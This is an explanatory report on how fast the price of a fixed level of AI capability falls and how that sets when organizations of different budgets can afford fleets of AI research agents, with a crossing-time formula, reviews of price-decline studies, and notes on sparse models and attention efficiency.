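# Falling AI Running Costs and How Many Organizations Can Automate AI Research

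## What is being estimated and the terms it needs

Running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model costs money, and the cost of getting a given quality of work from such models has fallen several-fold a year for several years. That work now includes writing training code, running experiments and reading the results for AI research. At first, only a few companies can afford to run thousands of copies of a capable model on this research around the clock. If the cost keeps falling, others will be able to afford it later. The length of the delay follows from simple arithmetic on a few inputs, most of them uncertain.

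The delay matters because AI systems that do AI research may make AI progress much faster. Forecasters call a period of such rapid progress a takeoff, and the delay partly determines how many organizations take part in it.

### Models, tokens and agents

Developers train a model by running a long computation that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it performs well on examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input, applying what it learnt in training. An organization that wants to run many copies of an existing model pays for inference and can leave the cost of training to somebody else.

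Providers charge for inference by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one. OpenAI charges its business customers one rate for the tokens a model reads (input), a higher rate for the tokens it writes (output), and a much lower rate for input that its servers have recently processed and stored (cached input). For GPT-6 Sol, a mid-range OpenAI model, the rates per million tokens are $2 for input, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input.

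OpenAI sells a closed model, which means the weights stay on the company's servers and customers pay the company's price. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. Many hosting firms compete to run it for a fee, which tends to keep its price near the cost of the hardware.

The usual way to judge whether two models are equally good is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A capability level is a given score on a given benchmark. This definition is used for convenience, since no exam measures the ability to do research, and there is no agreed test for the level that matters here ("good enough to do most of an AI researcher's job").

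An agent is a model with tools and a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A research agent is one session of such an AI running continuously on research.

A small, well-documented case shows what automated AI research can involve. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, left a coding agent to work alone for two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the 20 changes made training 11% faster. The agent repeatedly chose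 a change, edited the one file it had permission to edit, ran a training job of fixed length and checked a single score. Its instructions, in a plain text file, covered what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. The project had 630 lines of code, while the code at a leading laboratory is orders of magnitude larger. Karpathy expects the laboratories to automate research at full scale with swarms of agents that try ideas on small models and move the best ones to bigger models.

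For the provider, a day like that is a long series of requests. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures models and hardware, describes recorded sessions of coding agents fixing real software. The sessions last up to 200 turns, each consisting of one request and one reply. The average request carries about 27,000 tokens of input because it includes the session's history so far, while most replies are short. If 25,000 of those input tokens are cached and the reply is 500 tokens long, the turn costs 1.4 cents at GPT-6 Sol's rates: 0.5 cents for the cached input, 0.4 cents for the new input and 0.5 cents for the output.

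Between turns, the agent waits for its tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* reports a median wait of about a second in the coding sessions. A research agent may wait minutes or hours for an experiment without using any tokens, so its hourly token bill could be well below a coding agent's. But the experiment also needs computing power, which the token bill doesn't include.

### Three different prices

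When people say AI is getting cheaper or more expensive, they may mean any of three quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

The price per token is the rate a provider lists for using its model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of list prices, puts the median at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. The price per token is a poor guide to what a piece of work costs, because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that its rates were the same as those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Fable's score on a general index of ability at about 40% of the cost per task. The cost of a job can also vary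 with a single model, because asking it to reason harder can change the number of tokens it uses, even though the price per token stays the same.

The price at a fixed level is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score at a given date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, call it the "price of thought". Because it is a minimum over all available models, a single cheap release can lower it immediately. In a chart that Willison discussed, DeepSeek V4 Flash has an index score of 50 at about 2.8 cents a task, while several models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. When that model went on sale, the price at that level became about 2.8 cents a task. This report follows the price at a fixed level because the question is who can afford agents of a given ability. Published estimates of how fast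 this price falls include 5- to 10-fold and 13-fold a year.

The cost of running the newest model has risen, even though the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In the paper's example of how both can happen, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best available result costs ten times as much as the previous best.

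Two analyses disagree on whether the best agents are also becoming more expensive relative to people. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates agents' cost per hour of work using a performance-against-spending chart from the evaluation group METR. His figures range from 40 cents an hour for some models at their most economical to $350 for OpenAI's o3 at the limit of its ability, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but warns that the OpenAI prices may be too high. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, finds no rise in the ratio of AI cost to human cost across successive leading models. The reply tests the trend directly, which Ord's chart could not do, so the case for a rising ratio currently looks weak.

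Ord's figures give the cost of the amount of work a person would do in an hour. From here on, an agent-hour means one hour of an agent's running time, so his figures are not costs per agent-hour. If an agent does five hours of human work in one hour of running, $40 per hour of work is $200 per agent-hour.

### From a price to a date

The estimate needs five inputs. The values in the last column are made up, to show the method.

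| Input | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | p | Cost of one research agent for one hour, on the day outsiders can first buy or run a capable enough model | $10 |
| Fleet size | N | Number of agents that one organization runs at the same time | 1,000 |
| Annual decline factor | d | Number by which the price at a fixed level is divided each year | 10 |
| Access lag | L | Time from the day a leading laboratory first has the capability to the day outsiders can buy or run it | 6 months |
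| Budget | B | What an organization can spend on its fleet in a year | $5 million |

Fleet size depends partly on what counts as automating research. Karpathy used one agent, while in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario published in 2025, a leading company runs about a million copies of a superhuman system on 6% of its computing power. The access lag depends on which kind of model outsiders are waiting for. A closed model may go on sale soon after its developer has it working, or never, while open models that fit on a single consumer chip have trailed the best models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Budget has a separate value for each organization, and these values vary enormously. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone,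 vastly more than a university group has.

The first-year fleet cost, C, is the starting price times the fleet size times the 8,760 hours in a year. With the values in the table, C is $87.6 million. If the price is divided by d each year, then after t years the same fleet costs C divided by d to the power t. The crossing time T is the moment at which that figure equals the budget. Taking logarithms gives

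T = ln(C / B) / ln(d)

The crossing time T, in years, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first-year fleet cost (C) to the annual budget (B), divided by the natural logarithm of the annual decline factor. In the example, C / B is 17.5, so T is 2.86 / 2.30, or 1.24 years, about 15 months. With the access lag added, this organization gets its fleet about 21 months after the leading laboratory could have had one. An organization whose budget is C or more waits only for the access lag.

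The same formula shows when organizations with other budgets can afford the fleet. With the same fleet and the same rate of price decline, an organization with $50 million a year can afford it after 3 months, and one with $500,000 a year after 27 months. Each tenfold cut in budget adds a year because the price falls tenfold in a year. Counting how many organizations have each budget then gives the number able to run the fleet at any date.

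Because of the logarithm, T is less sensitive to errors in the agents' hourly cost or the fleet size than to errors in the decline factor. If the agents actually cost $20 an hour, or the fleet has to be twice as large, T grows by less than four months. If the price falls 5-fold a year instead of 10-fold, T goes from 15 months to 21, and for the organization with $500,000 it goes from 27 months to 39. An error in the decline factor changes T by the same proportion for every organization, so it adds more months for the poorer ones, which are the majority.

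Using one constant d is also a simplification. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, and more slowly as the level ages. If d is an average rate, rich organizations will therefore cross sooner than the formula predicts, and poor ones later. This can be corrected by applying a separate factor to each year and adding up the logarithms until they reach ln(C / B).

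### Why the number of organizations matters

A takeoff would depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the next round of work, so that progress might accelerate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capabilities that could follow. Karpathy's experiment did not create this loop, because his agent was improving a smaller model, not itself. Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration before 2030 plausible if AI begins to speed up AI research. They also consider it plausible that progress continues at its recent pace or slows down.

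If a takeoff happens, it could happen at only one or two firms. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading firm, OpenBrain, whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. A handful of executives, and any governments able to influence them, would then decide how fast to go and who benefits. Regulators would know which firms to watch. Two firms could agree to slow down far more easily than two hundred could, and a firm with a safe lead could use some of that time for testing. The same lead could also give the firm power that nobody else could check.

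If hundreds of organizations run comparable fleets, that last danger shrinks, because outsiders can reproduce the leaders' results and have similar tools to defend themselves. But any pause would then need hundreds of them to agree, and the least careful one may set the level of risk for everyone. Competition can also push them all to cut safety precautions to gain an advantage, which Bengio and colleagues call a "race to the bottom". People disagree about which of these worlds is more dangerous, but they all need an estimate of how many organizations can automate AI research to know which one to prepare for.

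The answer therefore depends on two durations, both measured from the day a leading laboratory can first automate its research. One is the access lag plus the crossing time, L + T, for an organization such as the hundredth by budget. The other is the length of the takeoff. If the hundredth organization needs 21 months and the takeoff lasts 12, the organization gets its fleet after the outcome is settled. If the takeoff lasts five years, the organization has more than three years left to compete.

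## Measuring how fast the price of a fixed capability level falls

The crossing time depends more on the annual decline factor than on any other input, and published values range from below 2 to about 900. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers priced. Studies differ in whether they track the cheapest model or the whole market, whether they price a million tokens or a finished task, and which years they cover.

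They also report the fall in different units. A price that falls 47% each quarter ends the year at 0.53 to the fourth power, or 7.9%, of its starting level, which is a decline factor of about 13. Economists often give a log rate r, the yearly drop in the natural logarithm of the price, which converts to a decline factor d = e^r. A log rate of 0.51 means d = 1.7, a fall of 40% a year, and a log rate of 2.56 means d = 13.

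### The threshold method

Most estimates of d come from a simple procedure:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it. The score fixes the capability level.
2. For each date, list the models on sale that reach that score.
3. Multiply the number of tokens each model uses on the test by its price per token, and keep the lowest result.
4. Plot the logarithm of that lowest cost against the date and fit a straight line, ln P(t) = a − r·t. The decline factor is e^r.

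METR (2026) calls the cost in step 3 "expenditure at fixed score", the least spending at which a given model reaches the target. This cost exists only for models that can reach the target. InnovationEval, an Epoch AI benchmark, tests whether leading models can automate AI research and development, and the answer in October 2026 was "not yet", according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Nobody can yet track the price of an automated researcher, so the decline factor has to come from capability levels that models have already passed.

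Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published the price lists behind their 2025 study, so anyone can follow the procedure by hand. They put GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at 33% when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Six models in turn were the cheapest way to score at least that much:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring 33% or more | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
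| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Each price is a weighted average of the input and output token prices, with input weighted three to one. The study used the price per token and left out the token counts in step 3, which is reasonable only if all the models use similar numbers of tokens. It therefore excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

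The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the actual prices fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts above the first price, at $53, and ends below the last one, at 8 cents. A straight line fits these prices only roughly because they fell in a few very large steps. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months, and from May to December 2024 the price of GPT-4's score went from 13 cents to 12.

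Scores also vary by chance. The standard error of a GPQA Diamond score is about 3 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku met the 33% threshold with exactly 33%. Because the method keeps only the cheapest model that meets the threshold, it tends to select cheap models that scored high by luck. The effect is small in this case, since Llama 3 70B met the same threshold at 89 cents six weeks later. Where only two or three cheap models are near the threshold, one lucky score can shift the whole line.

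### What the threshold studies found

In an early estimate from 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that the cost of a given level of model performance fell about tenfold a year (reported in Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*).

Cottier's team applied the threshold method to six benchmarks. They set a new threshold each time a model beat all earlier models, and required at least four models for each fit. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the threshold, with a median of 50-fold, over a period that Epoch AI gives as April 2023 to March 2025. The median was 200-fold when they used only data from January 2024 onwards.

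The top of that range deserves little weight because it extrapolates seven months of data to a full year. It comes from a line fitted to the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which falls close to 900-fold a year but is based on four models released over those seven months. In that time, the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents.

Gundlach and colleagues used more data and priced whole benchmark runs. They took token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 out of archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on the test. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. Instead of choosing one threshold, they fitted all scores at once:

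ln(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is the date in years and logit(s) is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date, and β₂ measures how fast the price of a fixed score changes, so the decline factor is e^(−β₂).

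Their main estimates use only models that were good value at release, meaning no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. They also ran the regression on all models.

| Benchmark | Annual decline factor, good-value models | 90% interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
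| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 |

The last row, software engineering, matters most for research agents and is the least certain. It is based on 13 prices, and its interval includes factors below 1, so software engineering at a fixed standard may not have become cheaper.

Gundlach's team give three reasons for finding a much slower fall in price than Cottier's team did. Recent models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens, which offsets part of the fall in token prices. Their data start in 2024, so they miss an earlier period when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per fit. The effect of higher token use is probably real but limited. Cottier's team checked six of their own trends against the full cost of running the test, and in the worst case the rate dropped from 400-fold a year to 200-fold.

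A cheap model that usually fails may be worse value than an expensive one that usually succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds to get the expected cost of one correct answer. If an attempt costs 10 cents and works one time in five, its cost-of-pass is 50 cents, which is worse value than the 33 cents for an attempt that costs 30 cents and works nine times in ten. By this measure, prices fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Cost-of-pass is a natural measure for research agents, but it leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. That check may be cheap when a training run produces a score, but judging whether an idea was worth trying is more expensive.

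The cost of a fixed score falls quickly on coding benchmarks, but the estimated rate depends heavily on the statistical method. On Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, an ordinary regression has the cost halving every 2.4 months, or falling about 31-fold a year. Fits to the same data that put some or all of the error in the other variable give halving times of 1.4 and 1.0 months, and the last of these is a fall of more than 3,000-fold a year. WeirdML, on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, gives similar results over a longer period. Its tasks resemble AI research more than exam questions do, so it is evidence against the low figure for SWE-bench Verified, but only weak evidence because the method can be off by a factor of a hundred.

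The latest large estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, written with Luke Emberson), which Roodman and Bye summarize. It covers about three years and five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

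Their best-known example concerns a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. At the end of January 2025 an OpenAI model could reach it for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, reached it for $0.0004. The rounded figures give a ratio of 750, and the unrounded ones 725. To turn this into an annual factor, raise it to the power 12/18:

725^(12/18) ≈ 81

So the price of that score fell about 81-fold a year, much faster than the 13-fold average. This shows how fast the price can fall, but a forecast shouldn't start from it.

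Roodman and Bye call the January model o3, but the date they give, January 31, 2025, is the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model. Zhu's price data first include o3-mini in February 2025, and OpenAI did not release the full o3 until April. If the 30 cents were the cost of the full o3, the fall would have taken about 15 months, and the annual factor would be more than twice as large.

### New levels get cheaper fastest

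The price of a fixed capability level falls an average of 13-fold a year, but Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows as the level ages. When a level is new, its price falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

They suggest that a company which reaches a level first can charge a premium until competitors arrive. A second reason is probably that a model that only just reaches a score often needs its highest reasoning setting and many tokens, while its successor reaches it easily. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or 5-fold a year.

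Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they sorted models by score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Since models reached the high scores last, this is consistent with a level's price falling more slowly as it ages, but also with prices falling faster for harder levels regardless of age.

However, when Cottier's team excluded data from before 2024, they found that prices fell faster, even at capability levels that models had reached earlier. If only a level's age mattered, the price declines at those levels should have slowed. The calendar year evidently matters too, perhaps because competition was unusually fierce in 2024. I still expect slowing with age to be a better guide than the calendar year, but its timing could easily be wrong by a year.

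Costs on individual benchmarks fall less steadily than either account implies. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of the FrontierMath score Epoch AI tracked in its 2026 report changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Someone who fitted a trend line in the spring of 2026 would have concluded that the decline had stalled.

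### Pricing the whole market

Official statistics usually measure inflation by tracking the price of the same product from month to month. This works badly for AI because providers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Buyers get much more for their money, even though the price of each model hardly changes.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, built an index that allows for this. He collected 21,024 list prices for text and code models and used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate a single capability number θ for each of 782 models. Then he ran a regression known as a hedonic index, which works the way a statistician compares house prices across years after adjusting for floor area:

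ln(price) = α + β · θ + δ(month) + error

The coefficient β, the price gradient, measures how much more a buyer pays for a more capable model in the same month. The month effects δ show how the price of a fixed capability level changes over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026 the index fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is a log rate of 0.51 a year, or a decline factor of 1.7. Tracking each model's own price gives a fall of only 7% a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, so the whole decline in the index came from better models. Their rising capability was worth 0.58 a year in logs at the prices buyers paid for it, and 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

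As in the threshold studies, the fall came in steps. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Its changes over that period add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

An earlier version of the paper reported a faster decline, 0.73 a year, because its price series ran through August 2026. The August prices came from live websites, while those for all earlier months came from archived pages, and the index dropped when the source changed. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu therefore ended the series in July, and 0.51 replaces the earlier figure.

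Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, which is closer to what a buyer of research agents wants to know. One version of the index rose 0.31 a year, another rose 0.79 and a third fell 0.48, and all the intervals include zero, so the data do not establish whether completed tasks became cheaper at a given quality. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest for their score in the Epoch AI data. As he points out, it cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

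### Contaminated benchmarks

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, and developers train models on internet text. A model that has seen the questions, or close copies of them, scores higher than it would on comparable new problems. Researchers call this contamination. A milder form occurs when developers choose training data that resemble a popular test. Cottier's team thought this had become more common since 2024.

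Zhu checked for contamination in the ten benchmarks that link the older and newer models on his capability scale. Two models of equal overall ability should do equally well on an uncontaminated benchmark, whatever year they came out. Six of the nine benchmarks he could test this way failed. Contamination would produce this pattern, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

He then rebuilt the scale without those six. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the decline was much slower. Without a correction for measurement error in the capability estimates, the log rate fell from 0.89 to 0.38. With a standard correction, it fell from 0.75 to 0.35. Under his main method, which he had chosen in advance and which gives the lowest rates, it fell from 0.51 to 0.34, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

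The index can change a lot even when the ranking stays the same, because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose that in one month a model costs $1 and a better one costs $2. If the scale puts them 0.7 units apart, the gradient is about 1.0, measured as the change in the natural log of price per unit of capability. If the typical model a year later is one unit better at the same price, the index counts this as a 63% fall in price. Now suppose that a cleaned scale keeps the two models in the same order but puts them 1.4 units apart. The gradient is then about 0.5, and the same one-unit improvement counts as a fall of only 39%.

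Much the same happened in Zhu's data. When he took the estimates at face value, removing the six suspect benchmarks lowered the typical gradient from 1.00 to 0.48, while the models' average improvement stayed at about 1.5 units.

Contamination can distort threshold studies more directly, because a small, cheap model can reach the threshold early if the test has leaked. In Cottier's price lists, Microsoft's small Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in 9 of the 21 fits. If its scores overstated its ability, all nine rates are too high. Nobody has repeated the threshold studies without the suspect benchmarks, so the size of the error is unknown. Contamination probably makes the published rates somewhat optimistic for research agents, because real research has no existing answers to leak.

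### Why the rates differ

| Study | Period | What it prices | Annual decline factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Cottier's team) | April 2023 to March 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model, without reasoning models | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run on good-value models | 5 to 12 |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | A benchmark question on the cheapest model | 13 |
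| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens, averaged over the models on sale | 1.7, or 1.4 to 2.4 across methods |

The measured rate of price decline depends on whether a study follows the cheapest model or the whole market. Within a single dataset, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for good-value models fell 1.4 to 3 times as fast as prices for all models. Many buyers pay for speed, familiarity or strengths that the benchmark doesn't test, so expensive models can stay on sale long after a cheaper one matches their score.

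But this can't explain the whole gap between Zhu and the others. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability level. That price fell 1.6-fold a year for models better than the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold for those in the top quarter, both far below 13-fold. Part of the reason may be that, for most of the period, Zhu was tracking the price of a capability level that had become ordinary. Only 14 models exceeded the lower level in January 2025, but 268 did by July 2026.

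Another part is that he measured the price per token, so he missed savings like the one in the FrontierMath example, where the newer model needed far fewer tokens. This measure can also make progress look faster than it is, as it did during the first wave of reasoning models, in late 2024 and early 2025, when token use rose.

The period measured also matters, particularly its last few months. Benjamin Dichter, in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, tracked the cost per task at a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, a third of which comes from agents' work. The cost fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August, or 56-fold in under six months. Zhu's index was flat for most of the same period. Both can be right, because a few very cheap releases can sharply cut the lowest price at one level while barely moving an average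 over hundreds of models. Annualizing Dichter's figure, which would give a fall of more than 3,000-fold a year, would be a mistake.

Finally, all these studies rely on list prices. Large customers negotiate discounts, and providers charge less for work that can wait and for cached input. The prices customers paid fell faster than list prices if discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank. Zhu found no public record of how discounts changed. His mix of three input tokens to one output token also suits a chatbot better than an agent, whose input is mostly cached. Changing the mix has a modest effect, since his log rate is 0.44 with equal parts of input and output and 0.57 with ten parts of input to one of output.

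List prices may also be below cost if providers are losing money to win customers. They can still be used to estimate who can afford a fleet as long as the subsidy lasts, because an organization pays the price, not the provider's cost.

### The rate for research agents

An organization that wants a fleet of research agents can test every model on its own work, choose the cheapest one that is good enough rather than an average one, and switch when something better comes out. It also pays for however many tokens the work takes to finish. The relevant rate is therefore how fast the lowest cost of completing a task falls. Roodman and Gundlach's team measured this rate, which Zhu's main index does not capture.

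The choice makes a large difference. For the organization in the earlier example, which has $5 million a year for a fleet that initially costs $87.6 million, a decline factor of 1.7 means waiting more than five years. The factors of 4.7 to 13 that Gundlach's and Roodman's teams found shorten the wait to between one and two years, and the median of 50 from Cottier's team shortens it to about nine months. I don't think Zhu's result should determine the assumed rate of decline, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of the highest estimates.

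Research agents may get cheaper more slowly than exam answers because exam questions are short, developers optimize for well-known tests, and some of the questions have leaked. A small model can match a large one on GPQA Diamond but still fail at a project that takes more than a day. The most similar work in the Gundlach study is software engineering, for which it estimates a 4.7-fold price fall per year, though that estimate is poor. However, prices have fallen fastest for new capability levels, and the capability that matters here will be new when outsiders first get it.

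Three decline paths cover most of what the evidence supports.

In the slow case, the price falls 5-fold every year. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for GPQA Diamond and for software engineering, and to the rate Roodman and Bye found for capability levels that are two years old.

**Middle.** The price falls 13-fold every year, the average in the Roodman and Emberson data.

**Fast, then slowing.** The price starts out falling at a rate of 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold over two years. Roodman and Bye give only the two ends, so the path between them is an assumption. The simplest one is that the log rate goes down in a straight line, from 4.32 to 1.54, and then stays there. For the first two years the total fall in the log of the price after t years is then

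4.32t − 0.69t²

This is a 37-fold fall in the first year and about a 9-fold fall in the second. The average over three years is 12-fold a year, close to the middle path, as expected if both describe the same data. The first year starts on the day a capable enough model first goes on sale, because the studies have no earlier prices.

| Path | Total fall after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
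|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5x | 25x | 125x |
| Middle | 13x | 169x | 2,197x |
| Fast, then slowing | 37x | 350x | 1,640x |

Prices could fall faster or slower than on any of these three paths. On the third path, the price falls about 136-fold in 18 months, but in the GPQA Diamond example it fell 725-fold in slightly less time. During a stall like the one in Zhu's index in early 2026, the price would fall more slowly than on any of the three.

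The crossing times below use the same example fleet of 1,000 agents at $10 an hour. They do not include the access lag.

| Annual budget | Slow | Middle | Fast, then slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| $5 million | 21 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| $500,000 | 39 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| $50,000 | 56 months | 35 months | 37 months |

The third path gives the shortest wait for the three larger budgets. At $50,000 the middle path gives a shorter one, because by then the third path's early burst of rapid decline is over and its price is falling only 4.7-fold a year. The wait depends more on whether the price follows the slow path or one of the other two. An organization with $500,000 a year waits a little over three years on the slow path and at most two years on the others.

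## How distillation, quantization and sparse models cut the cost

The three decline paths extrapolate past trends, which will continue only if their causes do. Some causes, such as better chips and thinner profit margins, lie outside the model, while others are changes that developers make to the model itself. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate technical progress by tracking the prices of open-weight models, whose hosts compete on price, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year, which includes both better models and better software for running them. If nothing else pushed prices down, the organization with $5 million a year would wait 31 months to afford the example fleet, compared with 9 to 21 months on the three paths.

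### What it takes to produce a token

To produce a token, a model multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter in use, called an active parameter, requires one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token.

The chip also has to move the parameters from its memory to its processors. In an earlier post on LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call the number of active parameters the most important factor in the price of serving a model, because arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to it. A chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to thousands of input tokens together, but it generates output one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters again for each one. This is probably part of why OpenAI charges five times as much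 for GPT-6 Sol's output as for its input.

The rule of twice the active parameters leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the session grows, and the server must also keep a record of the session in memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a new form of attention that compresses this record. With a million tokens of history, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the session memory of its predecessor, V3.2, despite having more active parameters. The smaller model, V4-Flash, needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the memory. The savings are small for short exam questions, so price trends based on exams may miss a saving for agents with long histories.

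### Using only part of the model

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Researchers call such a model sparse because most of its parameters go unused for each token.

Kimi K3 is a large current example of a sparse model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Hugging Face's model page, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts in each sparse layer, of which the router picks 16, plus two shared experts that always run. A dense model of the same total size would need 27 times as much arithmetic per token. The real saving in arithmetic is smaller,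 because a dense model with Kimi K3's ability would probably need far fewer than 2.8 trillion parameters.

Each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters, according to the dimensions on that page. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 97% of the model. The 16 experts chosen in each layer for each token total 49 billion parameters across all layers. The other 55 billion active parameters, mainly in attention and the shared experts, are used for every token.

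Sparsity reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the experts and the server has to hold them all. A server running a single session reads only 16 of the 896 experts, or 1.8%, for each token. Suppose instead that it writes tokens for 256 sessions at once and that each token's experts are an independent, even draw. The chance that no token needs a particular expert is then (1 − 16/896)^256, or about 1%, so the server reads nearly the whole model at each step. The amount read per token is still small, because each step produces 256 tokens. A fleet of 1,000 agents can supply enough simultaneous sessions for this, but a single agent can't.

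In price data for open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models offered the best value at moderate and high levels of spending, while dense ones were cheaper at the lowest scores. They warn that the sparse models in their sample are often newer and may be better for reasons other than sparsity.

Only the developer can choose a sparse design, because the choice comes before the expensive part of training. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough memory to hold the model can run it at the lower cost.

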